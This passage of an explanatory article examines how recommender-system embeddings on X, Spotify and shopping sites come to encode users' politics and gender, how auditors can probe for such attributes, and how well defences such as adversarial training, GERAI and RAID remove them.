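The use of two dimensions, instead of one running from left to right, may be due more to the method Faverjon and colleagues chose than to how recommenders represent politics. They treat it as a clue to that representation, but their method allows no negative numbers. A dimension therefore can't have the left at −1 and the right at +1, so each side needs its own. The same thing happened in the second factorisation of the four-shopper table, where each pair of shoppers had its own number.

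The websites provided another check of the labels. Earlier researchers had grouped 440 French media outlets by the hyperlinks between them, without using Twitter accounts. On the left-wing dimension, outlets in the "Left Wing" group stood 1.77 standard deviations from the average, and the next group, local media, only 0.48. On the right-wing dimension, the leading groups were "Identitarian" outlets at 1.18 and "Right Wing" ones at 0.81. This is strong evidence that the labels are correct, because the check did not use users' political scores.

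The result isn't very surprising, because left-wing users share left-wing newspapers. But the experiment does show that an ordinary recommender keeps this pattern with only twelve numbers per user and no political input. Everyone in the sample followed politicians, so politics probably shaped their sharing more than it shapes most people's.

### Age, gender and other explanations

Users under 30 in this sample were further left than older users, and women were further left than men, so a dimension that looks political could actually reflect age or gender. To check, the team used M3, a program that guesses a user's age and gender from their profile photo and text.

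The highest global factor on any of the twelve dimensions was 0.16 for age and 0.14 for gender. A dimension that separated men from women perfectly would score about 1.1 for gender in this sample, if each gender counts equally in the average. The left-wing dimension is more closely associated with politics than with age, so it does not merely reflect age.

Other attributes are harder to rule out. The strongest non-political associations with the two political dimensions were 0.45 for language, not far below the right-wing dimension's 0.59, and 0.4 for interest in ecology, which is itself close to being a political attribute. The team could identify an occupation for only 20.5 per cent of users and did not control for region, income or education.

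The comparison is also weaker than the Facebook study's adjustment for demographics, because the team compared how strongly each attribute was associated with a dimension but didn't check whether left-wing and right-wing users of the same age were still separated. Faverjon and colleagues accept that no set of controls can be complete and that their data can't show that politics caused anyone's position in the embedding.

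An earlier version of the experiment, Faverjon and Ramaciotti's *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems*, had already found dimensions that captured users' politics. In *Relations between political preferences of users and recommendation algorithms on social medias*, Faverjon adds that profession and language were the main influences in the raw sharing data, but politics became a significant influence in the embedding. If so, training a recommender can make politics more prominent than it was in the raw data. Faverjon suggests that this could help assess whether algorithms are partly responsible for polarisation, but an embedding can represent politics more clearly without making anyone more partisan.

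### Turning the political dimensions down

Because the team had the whole model, they could test directly whether it used the political dimensions. They multiplied each user's and each website's values on those two dimensions by $1-\alpha$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and computed new recommendations at each step. Recommendation scores are computed by multiplying the user's values by the website's, so the contribution of these dimensions is scaled by a factor of $(1-\alpha)^2$, which leaves a quarter of it at $\alpha=0.5$.

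The recommendations changed for every political group. Left-wing and right-wing users both got fewer sites from their own side and more from the centre. The model had therefore been using these dimensions, although some of the change may be due to other information they encoded, such as language and attitudes to elites.

Removing the political dimensions also made the lists less politically diverse. People had been sharing a mixture of partisan and mainstream media, and the model had recommended a similar mixture. After the change, large mainstream outlets replaced the partisan sites, and a far-left user's list didn't gain right-wing sites.

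The share of correct suggestions fell by 0.02 for right-wing users but by 0.11 for far-left users. Faverjon and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal, but a drop of 0.11 is substantial when the average before the change was 0.35.

### Suggestions donated by 682 people

X does not publish its users' embeddings. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) studies them indirectly, using account suggestions collected from the "Who to follow" panel. This panel reportedly leads to more than one in eight new follows.

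The researchers used data donation, in which people agree to share what a platform shows them or holds about them. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France donated 2,549,008 suggestions from X, recorded by a browser plug-in they had installed. The researchers studied these volunteers and the accounts that X had suggested to at least two of them, a total of 26,509 people and organisations. They also collected data on who followed whom within this group.

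Unlike test accounts, donation captures the suggestions that real people with years of history receive, but researchers can't choose who takes part. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) points out that people willing to donate may still not complete the process, and that those who do may differ from the rest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti paid volunteers nothing but offered each an analysis of the political diversity of their feed, which probably appealed most to people already interested in politics. Volunteers who answered a short survey tended to be left-leaning men over 35.

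### Reconstructing the embedding

The reconstruction relies on a description of the recommender by Twitter's own engineers. El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN*, explain how the company gave embeddings to users, posts and advertisements in a network with more than a billion nodes and 100 billion links. Each type of link, such as "follows", has an embedding too. The score for a link of type $r$ from user $s$ to account $t$ is

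$$f(s,r,t)=(\phi_s+\phi_r)\cdot\phi_t$$

where each $\phi$ is an embedding. Multiplying this out gives $\phi_s\cdot\phi_t+\phi_r\cdot\phi_t$. The first term measures how well the user and the account match. The second is the same for every user, so it acts as a general bonus for some accounts.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with the first tracking left and right. A user at (1, 0) is right-leaning, and the embedding for "Who to follow" links is (0, 0.5), so their sum is (1, 0.5). An account at (2, 1) gets a score of 2.5, and an account at (−1, 2) gets 0. The user would see the first account, which is also right-leaning.

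Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't know any of these numbers. They started with random ones, 256 for each account as in X's own design, and adjusted them until real links scored high and invented ones scored low. For every real link they made three invented ones by swapping in a different target. Some replacements were random, some were accounts that appeared often in the data, and some were friends of friends. Training maximised

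$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{suggested}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{followed}},\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_{\text{real}}\ln s(f)+\sum_{\text{invented}}\ln s(-f)$$

where $s$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, as in LightGCN. The weight $\alpha$ balances the suggestions against the follower links. A value of 0.626 predicted best on data set aside for tuning, with an AUC of 0.756, while using only suggestions or only follower links gave less than 0.65.

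The final test used suggestions held out from training and measured how well the reconstruction could distinguish accounts X had suggested from friends of friends it hadn't. The reconstruction had an AUC of 0.700, while three simple rules, such as suggesting the friends of friends with the most followers, had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.47. The reconstruction therefore captures something about how X chose its suggestions, but in three out of ten comparisons between a suggested and an unsuggested account, it ranks the unsuggested account higher.

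Part of the gap may come from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simplification of giving each user a single embedding. El-Kishky and colleagues describe a refinement that gives each user several, so that somebody interested in both football and cookery isn't placed halfway between the two. In their test of account suggestions, using several embeddings put 3.70 per cent of the right accounts in the top ten, compared with 0.58 per cent for a single embedding.

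### Finding the left-right direction

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes two sets of measurements on the same people and looks for a weighted sum of each set such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had 256 numbers per person on one side and a single attribute, such as political position, on the other. With only one attribute, CCA comes down to finding the weights $w$ that solve

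$$\max_w\ \operatorname{corr}(\Phi w,\,a)$$

where each row of $\Phi$ is a user's embedding and $a$ lists the users' values for the attribute. The answer is the same, apart from scale, as the weights from an ordinary linear regression that predicts the attribute from the embedding. The weights define a direction, and $\Phi w$ gives each user's position along it.

In the second factorisation of the four-shopper table, for example, CCA would give the two numbers weights of 1 and −1.

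The political scores came from a dataset of French users who followed at least three members of parliament, which covered 8,249 of the 26,509 accounts. The researchers used M3 again for age and gender, and measured interest in news as the share of a user's last 200 posts that a classifier labelled as news. They fitted a separate direction for each attribute.

| Attribute | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
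|---|---|---|
| Left-right position | 0.887 | 79% |
| Hostility to elites | 0.863 | 74% |
| Interest in news | 0.848 | 72% |
| Popularity | 0.730 | 53% |
| Age | 0.562 | 32% |
| Gender | 0.384 | 15% |

Errors in M3's predictions will have lowered the figures for age and gender somewhat. The predictions matched volunteers' reports fairly well, with an F1 of 0.84 for gender and 0.82 for age group, so errors are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

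The left-right direction was also largely separate from the others. Users' positions along it correlated most strongly with popularity (0.404). The correlations with the age direction (0.172) and the gender direction (−0.275) were weaker, so age and gender can't account for most of the left-right ordering. As in the sharing experiment, the published comparisons don't cover income, education or region.

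### Projecting politics out, again and again

A correlation of 0.887 shows that the reconstructed embedding encodes politics and that someone with labelled users can infer users' politics from it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the left-right direction affected suggestions by removing it from the embedding and computing the suggestions again.

If $w$ has length 1, the part of a user's embedding that lies along it is $(w\cdot\phi)\,w$. Subtracting this part,

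$$\phi'=\phi-(w\cdot\phi)\,w$$

leaves every user at zero on that direction and changes nothing at right angles to it. In the two-number example, removing the first number changes the user's sum from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). The account on the same political side now scores 0.5 and the one on the other side scores 1, so the order of the suggestions reverses.

One round of removal usually isn't enough. Suppose one number in an embedding is a person's politics and another is their politics plus an unrelated taste for jazz. CCA picks the first number because it predicts politics perfectly. After that number is removed, the second still predicts politics fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.7 if politics and taste for jazz vary equally. A second round removes the second number too, along with the information about taste for jazz.

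Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore fitted a new direction after each removal and removed that one too. They stopped when the best remaining correlation fell below about 0.194, the threshold for statistical significance. This procedure removes only what a weighted sum can detect, and other methods have different tradeoffs.

They then computed 50 suggestions for each user with the original embedding and 50 with the altered one. They measured the political diversity of each list by the standard deviation of the suggested accounts' left-right positions. The altered embedding increased diversity by a Cohen's $d$ of 0.477, which is the difference in average diversity divided by the standard deviation of diversity across lists. If diversity follows a bell curve, a random list from the altered embedding is more diverse than a random original list about 63 per cent of the time.

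The mix of topics that the suggested accounts posted about barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.948 between before and after (1 would mean an identical mix). The suggested accounts also matched each user's level of interest in news about as closely as before.

The topic measure understates what was lost in the removal. The classifier sorts posts into 19 broad topics, such as science and technology or news and social concern. It puts news posts by a socialist and a nationalist under the same topic, though a user might want to follow only one of them. The altered embedding also contained 20.6 per cent less information about which suggestions X had actually made. The researchers ran the comparison entirely on their own computers, so there is no record of whether anyone would have followed the new suggestions.

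Still, the test shows that the left-right direction influenced the ranking in the reconstruction. Removing left-right position changed the suggestions more than removing any other attribute the researchers tried. Part of that difference may come from the method, because an attribute that takes more rounds to remove also causes more of the embedding to be removed.

Diversity rose in this experiment, where the recommender suggested accounts, but fell when Faverjon and colleagues weakened the political dimensions of their own recommender, which suggested news sites. Mainstream newspapers replaced partisan sites in their recommendations because they attract people from every camp. With accounts, the matches that remained after the removal apparently crossed political lines more often, so users got a wider mix of left and right. Removing politics from a recommender can therefore raise or lower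 political diversity, and anyone who wanted more diverse suggestions would have to test the effect each time.

### How much to trust the 0.887

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted the left-right direction on the 8,249 users with political scores and calculated the 0.887 correlation on those same users, not on held-out users. CCA can adjust 256 weights, which is enough to find some correlation even with meaningless numbers. They got the threshold of 0.194 by shuffling the scores 10,000 times and fitting a new direction each time. With so many users per weight, however, overfitting can't have added much to the correlation. A standard correction for the number of weights lowers it only to about 0.88.

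A more serious problem is that both sides of the correlation depend on who follows whom. The political scores came from a model that places users near the members of parliament they follow:

$$P(i\text{ follows }j)=s\big(a_i+b_j-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2\big)$$

where $a_i$ reflects how many accounts the user follows, $b_j$ how popular the politician is, $\gamma$ sets the scale, and the $x$s are their political positions. The reconstructed embedding relied heavily on following as well. It used 4,441,670 follower links but only 110,164 links from suggestions. Each suggestion counted 1.67 times as much as a follow, which still left the follower links with about 96 per cent of the total weight.

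The 0.887 correlation therefore partly measures how well two summaries of the follower network agree. Testing on held-out users wouldn't solve this, because their scores and embeddings would also come from follower links. The finding is still informative because X's own embedding also learned from follower links, so if politics is easy to recover from them, X's recommender could recover it too. But the correlation within X's real embedding could be noticeably higher or lower.

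Some of the researchers' checks go beyond the scored users. They listed the words, hashtags and followed accounts that were unusually common in the tenth of accounts at each end of the left-right direction, and report that these fit the expected politics. The words and hashtags are more useful evidence because they don't come from follower links. The researchers also found that followers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing members of parliament appeared in that order along the direction, but this check also relies on follower links.

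Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could have run a better test by using the political positions that volunteers could state when they installed the plug-in. They used these answers only to check the attributes they had inferred. If they had compared the answers with the volunteers' positions along the left-right direction, one side of the correlation would have come from a source other than follower links.

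The sharing experiment helps with this problem because it compared political scores based on whom users follow with embeddings based on the websites they share. The embeddings still contained a left-right axis, though X never ran this recommender.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also rebuilt the embedding under different conditions and measured how much of the original each new version reproduced. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match after the best linear adjustment.

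| Change | $R^2$ with the original |
|---|---|
| Training again on the same data | 0.848 |
| Adding 19.6% invented suggestions, to stand for those seen on phones | 0.842 |
| Adding 39.2% invented suggestions | 0.818 |
| Dropping 36.9% of the volunteers' follows | 0.802 |
| Only suggestions from before May 2023 | 0.784 |
| Only suggestions from after May 2023 | 0.773 |
| Only male volunteers | 0.654 |
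| Only left-leaning volunteers | 0.611 |
| Only volunteers over 35 | 0.552 |

Training twice on identical data gives 0.848, so that is the realistic maximum. Compared with that, missing phone data and changes in who followed whom make little difference. The choice of volunteers makes a much larger difference, although those versions also used data from far fewer people (186 for the over-35s). These figures measure only how stable the whole embedding is, not how close it is to X's or whether the left-right direction in particular persisted after each change.

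The reconstruction also leaves out steps after scoring, such as moderation and rules that keep lists varied. X's main feed has influences of its own, and matching people by politics can't explain all of its slant. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, found that in November 2024 the feed amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts. Matching alone would have given the left-leaning accounts fewer such posts.

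X has since changed much of its software. According to the documentation X (2026) released with the code for its main feed, a model based on Grok, the language model from its sister company xAI, now ranks posts by predicting whether a user will like, share or block them. But the system still finds posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by comparing embeddings of users and posts by their dot product. A left-right direction could form in those embeddings for the same reasons as before, but suggestions collected in 2023 and 2024 can't show whether one has.

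### From follows to purchases

The mechanism also applies to shops that recommend by comparing embeddings, because they learn from links between customers and products in much the same way. Training in the French experiments did not require political labels.

The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to purchase data. Following a politician or sharing a newspaper article is a political act much more often than buying a kettle is. Both French samples also leaned towards people interested in politics, because one included only users who followed politicians and the other had political scores only for users who did. One direction explains 79 per cent of the variation in these users' politics, but that is weak evidence of how well a shop's embedding would place an ordinary customer.

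The attributes may well rank differently in a shop's recommender too. Gender had the weakest correlation of the six on X, but it was the easiest trait to predict from the Amazon purchase histories. In a general shop's recommender, more of the embedding would probably encode gender and age than politics. A bookshop's recommender would be closer to X's, since some books are political.

A general shop's embedding could still encode politics, but more weakly. The payment card study showed that spending contains political information, at least for people committed enough to donate.

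Repeating the X study on a shop would require customers to donate the recommendations they were shown, a published account of how the shop scores its products, and political labels for the customers. The Amazon customers who shared their purchase histories supplied none of these.

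## Testing embeddings for a learned attribute, and trying to remove it

A shop's own engineers already have the embeddings, so they don't need donated recommendations or a reconstruction. Beattie and colleagues, who had this access at Spotify, adapted several tests from research on gender bias in language software so that any company could run them on its own recommender.

### The Spotify tests

The team tested the part of the podcast system that picks candidate podcasts for each user, before other software ranks them. They sampled 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States, along with 31,181 English-language podcasts. They focused on true crime, which has more women in its audience, and sport, which has more men. They ran every test on both versions of the model, with and without gender as an input.

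They first used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. Men and women formed separate clusters, even though gender was not an input. However, the plot exaggerates the split because it shows only the 400 users, out of 19,000, whose embeddings were most typical of their gender.

Next, the team looked for a gender direction in three ways. They subtracted the average woman's embedding from the average man's, took the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell men from women, and ran PCA on the differences between randomly paired men and women. They then checked whether each direction separated men from women and whether users' embeddings aligned with it better than random vectors did. The direction from random pairs failed, presumably because two random people differ mostly in tastes unrelated to gender. The other two passed,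 but when the model had gender as an input, the cosine similarity between them was 0.79, an angle of about 38 degrees, so a model doesn't have one definitive gender direction.

The third test scores each podcast $e$ by how much closer it lies to women than to men:

$$\text{association}(e)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\cos(e,f)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\cos(e,m)$$

Here $F$ and $M$ are the sets of women and men. A podcast with an average cosine of 0.20 to women and 0.05 to men scores 0.15. The team added up the scores in each genre and compared the totals. Dropping gender as an input shrank the gap between the totals for true crime and sport by about a fifth, from 612 to 481. But the effect size, which is the gap between the genres' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, only fell from 1.81 to 1.78.

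Beattie and colleagues measured how gendered each podcast genre is by the average cosine between its podcasts and the gender direction. By this measure, sport is 8 per cent more strongly gendered than true crime with the classifier's direction (−0.142 against 0.132), and 70 per cent more with the difference between averages (−0.234 against 0.138). They conclude that sport is much more strongly gendered because its total is almost six times the size (−521 against 91), but totals also grow with the number of podcasts in a genre.

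Finally, the team tried to predict users' gender from podcast embeddings alone. They averaged the embeddings of three podcasts from each user's history and trained a classifier on the averages. It was right 83.2 per cent of the time when the recommender had gender as an input and 82.9 per cent when it didn't. Removing that input had made users' own embeddings much less predictive of gender, but it made almost no difference to how well the podcast embeddings predicted it. Another team at the company could use these podcast embeddings in a new product without knowing that they contain information about gender.

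Without gender as an input, the classifier misclassified fewer women as men (11.3 per cent, down from 17.9) and more men as women (23.7 per cent, up from 15.7). A similar shift in another test led Beattie and colleagues to suggest that the embeddings distinguish "male" from "not male". But the classifier's cutoff may just have moved, which they could have checked by reporting the AUC.

These tests all measure whether gender is encoded in the embeddings and can be read from them. The team left testing the final ranked lists for future work, so the study doesn't establish how much gender changed what anyone saw.

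### A procedure for other recommenders

An auditor with access to a shop's model could proceed as follows.

1. Obtain attribute labels lawfully for a sample of customers, most simply by asking volunteers, and set some of these people aside for testing. With 200 people from each group in the test set, chance alone would rarely push the AUC above about 0.56, so a modest survey can be enough.
2. Train a probe on the embeddings of the remaining volunteers and score it on the people set aside.
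3. Shuffle the labels and repeat step 2 many times. If the real score beats nearly all the shuffled ones, the attribute is encoded, and anyone with the same embeddings and labels can read it.
4. Train a classifier on the raw purchases of the same people. Comparing it with the probe shows how much of what the purchases reveal is still readable in the embeddings.
5. Change the attribute's direction in the embeddings, recompute the recommendations, and compare the result with what happens after an equally large change in a random direction. Only this step can support the claim that the recommender uses the attribute.

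Steps 3 and 4 follow advice in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of similar tests on language models. In language research, researchers shuffle labels to check whether a probe has memorised words that appear in both training and testing. Here, each customer should appear only once, so a shuffled score well above 0.5 would suggest duplicate accounts or some other mistake.

In step 4, either the embeddings or the raw purchases may give the better predictions. Embeddings computed only from purchases can't contain more information about a customer's politics than the purchases do. But a probe trained on a few hundred labelled people may still do better with 100 numbers than with 100,000 product columns, in which case the recommender has made politics easier to predict.

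Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's projection test on X was a version of step 5. An auditor can also amplify a direction. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) describes doing this in a film recommender. Boosting the part that had come to represent the director David Lynch moved users' embeddings towards *Blue Velvet* and *Mulholland Drive* more than towards his more experimental *Eraserhead*.

### How probes mislead

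A probe can detect an attribute that doesn't affect the recommendations. Suppose each user's embedding has one number for interest in cookery and another for gender, and every product's embedding has the same value in the gender position. Gender then adds the same amount to every product's score for a given user, so it can't change the order of the suggestions, even though a probe can predict it perfectly from the user's embedding. Belinkov describes a similar result in language models trained on data in which a property could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict that property.

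A weak probe can miss an attribute that the embeddings contain. If women's embeddings lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), every weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUC of 0.5, but their product is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. *FairSplit* (2026) reports this problem in a system that splits an image model's embeddings into a "sensitive" part and a "fair" part. Linear probes on the fair part identified the sensitive attribute with 50 to 64 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, but a small neural network recovered it in every setting. An auditor should therefore try both linear and nonlinear probes before concluding that an attribute is absent.

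Step 5 also has a weakness, because it relies on a probe to find the direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use features that merely correlate with an attribute, even when the attribute's own features would suffice for perfect accuracy. Suppose the recommender uses only the cookery number, but cookery and gender are correlated among the volunteers, so the probe gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1. A woman at (1, 1) and a man at (1, −1) like cookery equally. Projecting out the probe's direction moves her to (0.16, −0.12) and him to (1.12, −0.84), so the recommender now shows him far more cookery than her. An auditor would see the recommendations change and conclude that the recommender had been using gender, when the test had introduced the difference.

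In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on text models, projection destroyed more useful information as the correlation grew, until some classifiers did no better than chance. Some of this damage is likely in a shop, where politics and gender correlate with many tastes. It would make the change in X's suggestions after the projection weaker evidence that the recommender used the attribute. An auditor could reduce the problem by training the probe on men and women with similar purchases, though this gets harder the more the groups' tastes differ.

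### Training a recommender against an attacker

A company that finds an attribute in its embeddings may want to remove it. One approach is adversarial training, in which the recommender learns alongside an attacker. Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning*, trained a film recommender to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{recommender}}-\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{attacker}}$$

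where $\mathcal L_{\text{attacker}}$ is large when the attacker guesses users' gender, age and occupation badly, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. To test the defence, the team trained a separate attacker that saw the films a person had rated and those recommended to them. On a small MovieLens dataset with 943 users, this attacker's AUC for gender fell from 0.766 to 0.604. The share of the top 35 suggestions that matched films held back for testing slipped only from 0.156 to 0.152.

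The defence may account for less of the drop in AUC than these figures suggest. The test replaced 35 to 45 films in each person's history with recommended ones, and the protected AUC fell as that number rose. But the unprotected AUC stayed at 0.7662, which suggests that the team measured it on intact histories. If so, part of the drop comes from deleting over a quarter of an average person's real ratings.

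Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, tried instead to remove gender from the embeddings. During training, they attached an attacker, a model that predicts gender from the embedding, and reversed its training signal so that the embedding changed in ways that made gender harder to predict. They then froze the recommender and trained a new attacker. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on women and on men, fell from 0.71 to 0.57 on MovieLens and from 0.72 to 0.61 on music data. Guessing gives 0.50.

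The new attackers consistently did better than the built-in one. On MovieLens the built-in attacker's score had dropped to nearly 0.50, so anyone relying on it would have thought the attribute had been removed. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) had also found that adversarial training removed only some of the information from text models.

The protection itself had little effect on ranking quality. On MovieLens, a standard measure of that quality fell from 0.621 to 0.593 with the protection, but it also fell to 0.591 in an ordinary model trained for just as long.

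### GERAI and calibrated noise

Adding noise is another option. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, used it in a graph recommender called GERAI. Their method relies on differential privacy, which limits how much one piece of data can affect a program's output. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry, and any set of outputs $O$, a program $f$ must satisfy

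$$\Pr[f(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(D')\in O]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy and requires more noise.

GERAI adds noise to the description of each user, which includes gender, age, occupation and statistics about their ratings, and keeps only eight randomly chosen features. It also adds noise to the formula that the recommender minimises in training.

The attacker sees a person's rated films and the recommender's suggestions. On the small MovieLens dataset, with five suggestions per person, the attacker's F1 fell from 0.851 to 0.760 for gender, from 0.697 to 0.677 for age, and from 0.277 to 0.260 for occupation. A measure of how well the top five suggestions recovered held-back films dropped from 0.365 to 0.333, or about 9 per cent.

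The 0.851 baseline favors GERAI because the unprotected model received users' gender as an input. Against an ordinary recommender without that input, the attacker scored 0.810, only 0.05 higher than against GERAI. A simpler attacker, naive Bayes, had an F1 of 0.429 with or without the protection.

GERAI's formal guarantees also cover less than they seem to. The noise in training has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4, but it protects only one training example, such as a single comparison between two films. Gender shows up across a person's whole history, so hiding one comparison doesn't hide it. For the user description, $\varepsilon$ is 20, which allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of about 485 million. The noise still obscures individual features, but the formal guarantee for the whole description is almost meaningless. The attacker also sees the person's real ratings, which GERAI doesn't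 change.

### RAID and making groups look alike

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, try to give men's and women's embeddings the same distribution, so that no classifier can separate them. Training begins normally and then switches to minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{recommender}}+\eta\sum_i W_2^2(P_i,P^*)$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of embeddings in group $i$, $P^*$ is a common target, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the protection. $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance that a group's embeddings would have to move to match the target.

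Suppose each embedding is one number, with two men at 1 and 3 and two women at 5 and 7. If the target has points at 3 and 5, the men each move up by 2 and the women each move down by 2. Each group then has one person at 3 and one at 5, so the embeddings no longer reveal gender but still distinguish the two men from each other, and likewise the two women. Moving everyone to 4 would also hide gender, but it would erase every other difference between them. The method therefore favours targets that are spread out, and places them closer to larger groups so that fewer people have to move far.

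In this attack, someone has obtained the users' embeddings and knows the attribute for some of them. Feng and colleagues trained the attack model on 80 per cent of users and tested it on the rest, though training on 40 per cent was enough for an effective attack on unprotected embeddings. They used MovieLens, two music datasets, and data from the video app Kuaishou in which user attributes are coded as unnamed features. The table gives some results for gender. The hit rate is the share of users whose one held-back item appeared in their top ten suggestions.

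| Data and recommender | Attacker's balanced accuracy | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, matrix factorisation | 0.749 → 0.500 | 0.104 → 0.089 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.702 → 0.500 | 0.100 → 0.085 |
| LFM-2B music, LightGCN | 0.616 → 0.500 | 0.034 → 0.031 |
| Last.fm music, matrix factorisation | 0.712 → 0.486 | 0.105 → 0.105 |
| Last.fm music, LightGCN | 0.731 → 0.644 | 0.112 → 0.112 |

The hit rate fell by an average of 6.4 per cent across all the tests, but by about 15 per cent for these two recommenders on MovieLens. The last row is an important exception, because LightGCN's recommendations on Last.fm got no worse, though the attacker could still identify gender well above chance. Last.fm was also the largest dataset, with 130,046 users, which makes it the closest of the four to a real shop.

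The scores of exactly 0.500 may mean that the attacker's training failed, not that the information is gone, since an attacker that gives everyone the same answer gets 0.500. Feng and colleagues also tried other attackers on MovieLens. Most scored close to 0.5 or below it, but a support vector machine scored 0.41, and reversing its answers would give 0.59. A score below 0.5 can occur when a method equalises the groups across all users at once, because any difference left among the users the attacker trains on must then be offset by an opposite difference among the rest. RAID therefore removed most of the readable gender information in this test, but perhaps not all of it.

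Other defences did worse in the same experiments. Adding noise to finished embeddings cut the hit rate by an average of 58 per cent. *FedAU2* (2025) points out that such noise generally can't target one attribute, so it also degrades the other information in the embeddings. Adversarial training backfired in one case, raising the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender from 0.716 to 0.982 with a neural recommender on Last.fm. This is probably because adversarial training rewards a recommender for making its built-in attacker wrong. If that attacker is wrong about almost everyone, the embeddings still separate men from women, and a new attacker can learn which group is which.

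### Attributes that survive removal

The clearest evidence from 2026 that attributes can survive removal comes from classifiers, not recommenders. In *FairSplit*, a non-linear probe recovered the removed attribute. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that an attribute can be hard to detect across a whole population but still detectable within parts of it. On a standard set of US census records, removal cut a probe's AUC for a protected attribute from 0.93 to about 0.57. Among people with the same outcome, such as high earners, the AUC was still as high as 0.85.

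This can happen if a number is high for women among high earners but low among low earners, so the differences cancel out overall. Similarly, a probe of a shop's embeddings could fail to detect politics among all customers but detect it among people who buy outdoor equipment. Removing the attribute within each outcome group lowered the highest within-group AUC to 0.56 but left the overall figure slightly higher, at about 0.62. An auditor should therefore repeat the probe within large groups of similar customers.

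Recommendation lists can also leak an attribute, and more people can see them than can see embeddings. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports inferring gender from lists with up to 76 per cent accuracy on the larger MovieLens dataset, less than five points better than always answering "man". If a defence gave men's and women's embeddings the same distribution, lists computed from them would not reveal gender either, but Feng and colleagues tested only the embeddings. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) instead examines altering the lists before release, which also involves a trade-off between privacy and quality.

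These defences protect customers from outsiders. Beigi et al. and Zhang et al. both assume the recommender's operator is trustworthy. The operator still has the purchase records, and can train a classifier on them to predict the attribute, whatever it does to the embeddings.

### The need for sensitive labels

An auditor can't test whether embeddings reveal politics without knowing some customers' politics, and political labels are even scarcer than gender labels. A shop that has deleted its gender column, or never had one, can't check whether its recommender has learned gender anyway. Beattie and colleagues note that researchers outside companies have rarely studied bias related to users' gender because they can't get the labels, and that companies don't always publish what they find.

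Removing an attribute takes many more labels than testing for it. Labels from a few hundred volunteers may be enough for a probe, but RAID can align a user's embedding only if that user's group is known. A company would therefore have to collect the sensitive information on a large scale to remove it from its embeddings.

It would also need labels for each attribute it wanted to hide. When Beigi and colleagues trained their recommender against an attacker that predicted only gender, the AUC for gender fell to 0.533, but the AUC for age fell only from 0.705 to 0.679. *LEGO* (2025) is designed to remove several attributes at once, but the attacks it defends against are trained separately on labels for each attribute.

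Guessed labels can bias an audit in either direction. If a probe is right about 82 per cent of people but one label in ten is wrong at random, its measured accuracy is about 76 per cent, so the audit understates how much the embeddings reveal. If the auditor guesses customers' politics from their purchases, the audit overstates it, because the probe can score well just by recovering the rule that produced the labels.

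Bringing in an outside auditor who already has labelled volunteers would avoid some of this, but the company would have to share its embeddings. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) shows that this is risky even if the company shares only product embeddings made from text. Someone who obtains them can often work out which products they represent, and this can help re-identify users.

A probe also can't find an attribute that nobody thought to label, which Belinkov counts among the method's basic limitations. Spotify's engineers looked for gender because they had it on record, and their results don't show whether the same embeddings separate Democrats from Republicans.

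## Whether recommendations change what shoppers choose

An auditor can test whether a shop's recommendations depend on the political direction in its embeddings by altering that direction. The test doesn't show whether the recommendations change what shoppers buy, since shoppers may ignore them or may already have planned to buy the products.

Ruch and colleagues, who proposed the filter effect, offer one piece of evidence for it in a footnote. A simulated search that started from political books and followed only links between products reached 344,621 products. Their full sample, which also followed links through reviewers, contained 18.8 times as many. They attribute the gap to filtering by Amazon's recommender. But reviewer links connect any products the same person has reviewed, so adding them would extend the search even if the recommender filtered nothing. The comparison also doesn't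 measure whether the products were political.

### How a jacket could lead to a memoir

Suppose that in the four-shopper table, a is a camouflage jacket, b is a conservative memoir, c is a juicer, d is a liberal memoir and e is a roll of bin bags. Shoppers 1 and 2 bought a, b and e, and shoppers 3 and 4 bought c, d and e. The cosine formula then gives these similarities:

| Pair | Buyers in common | Similarity |
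|---|---|---|
| Jacket and conservative memoir | 2 | 2/√(2 × 2) = 1 |
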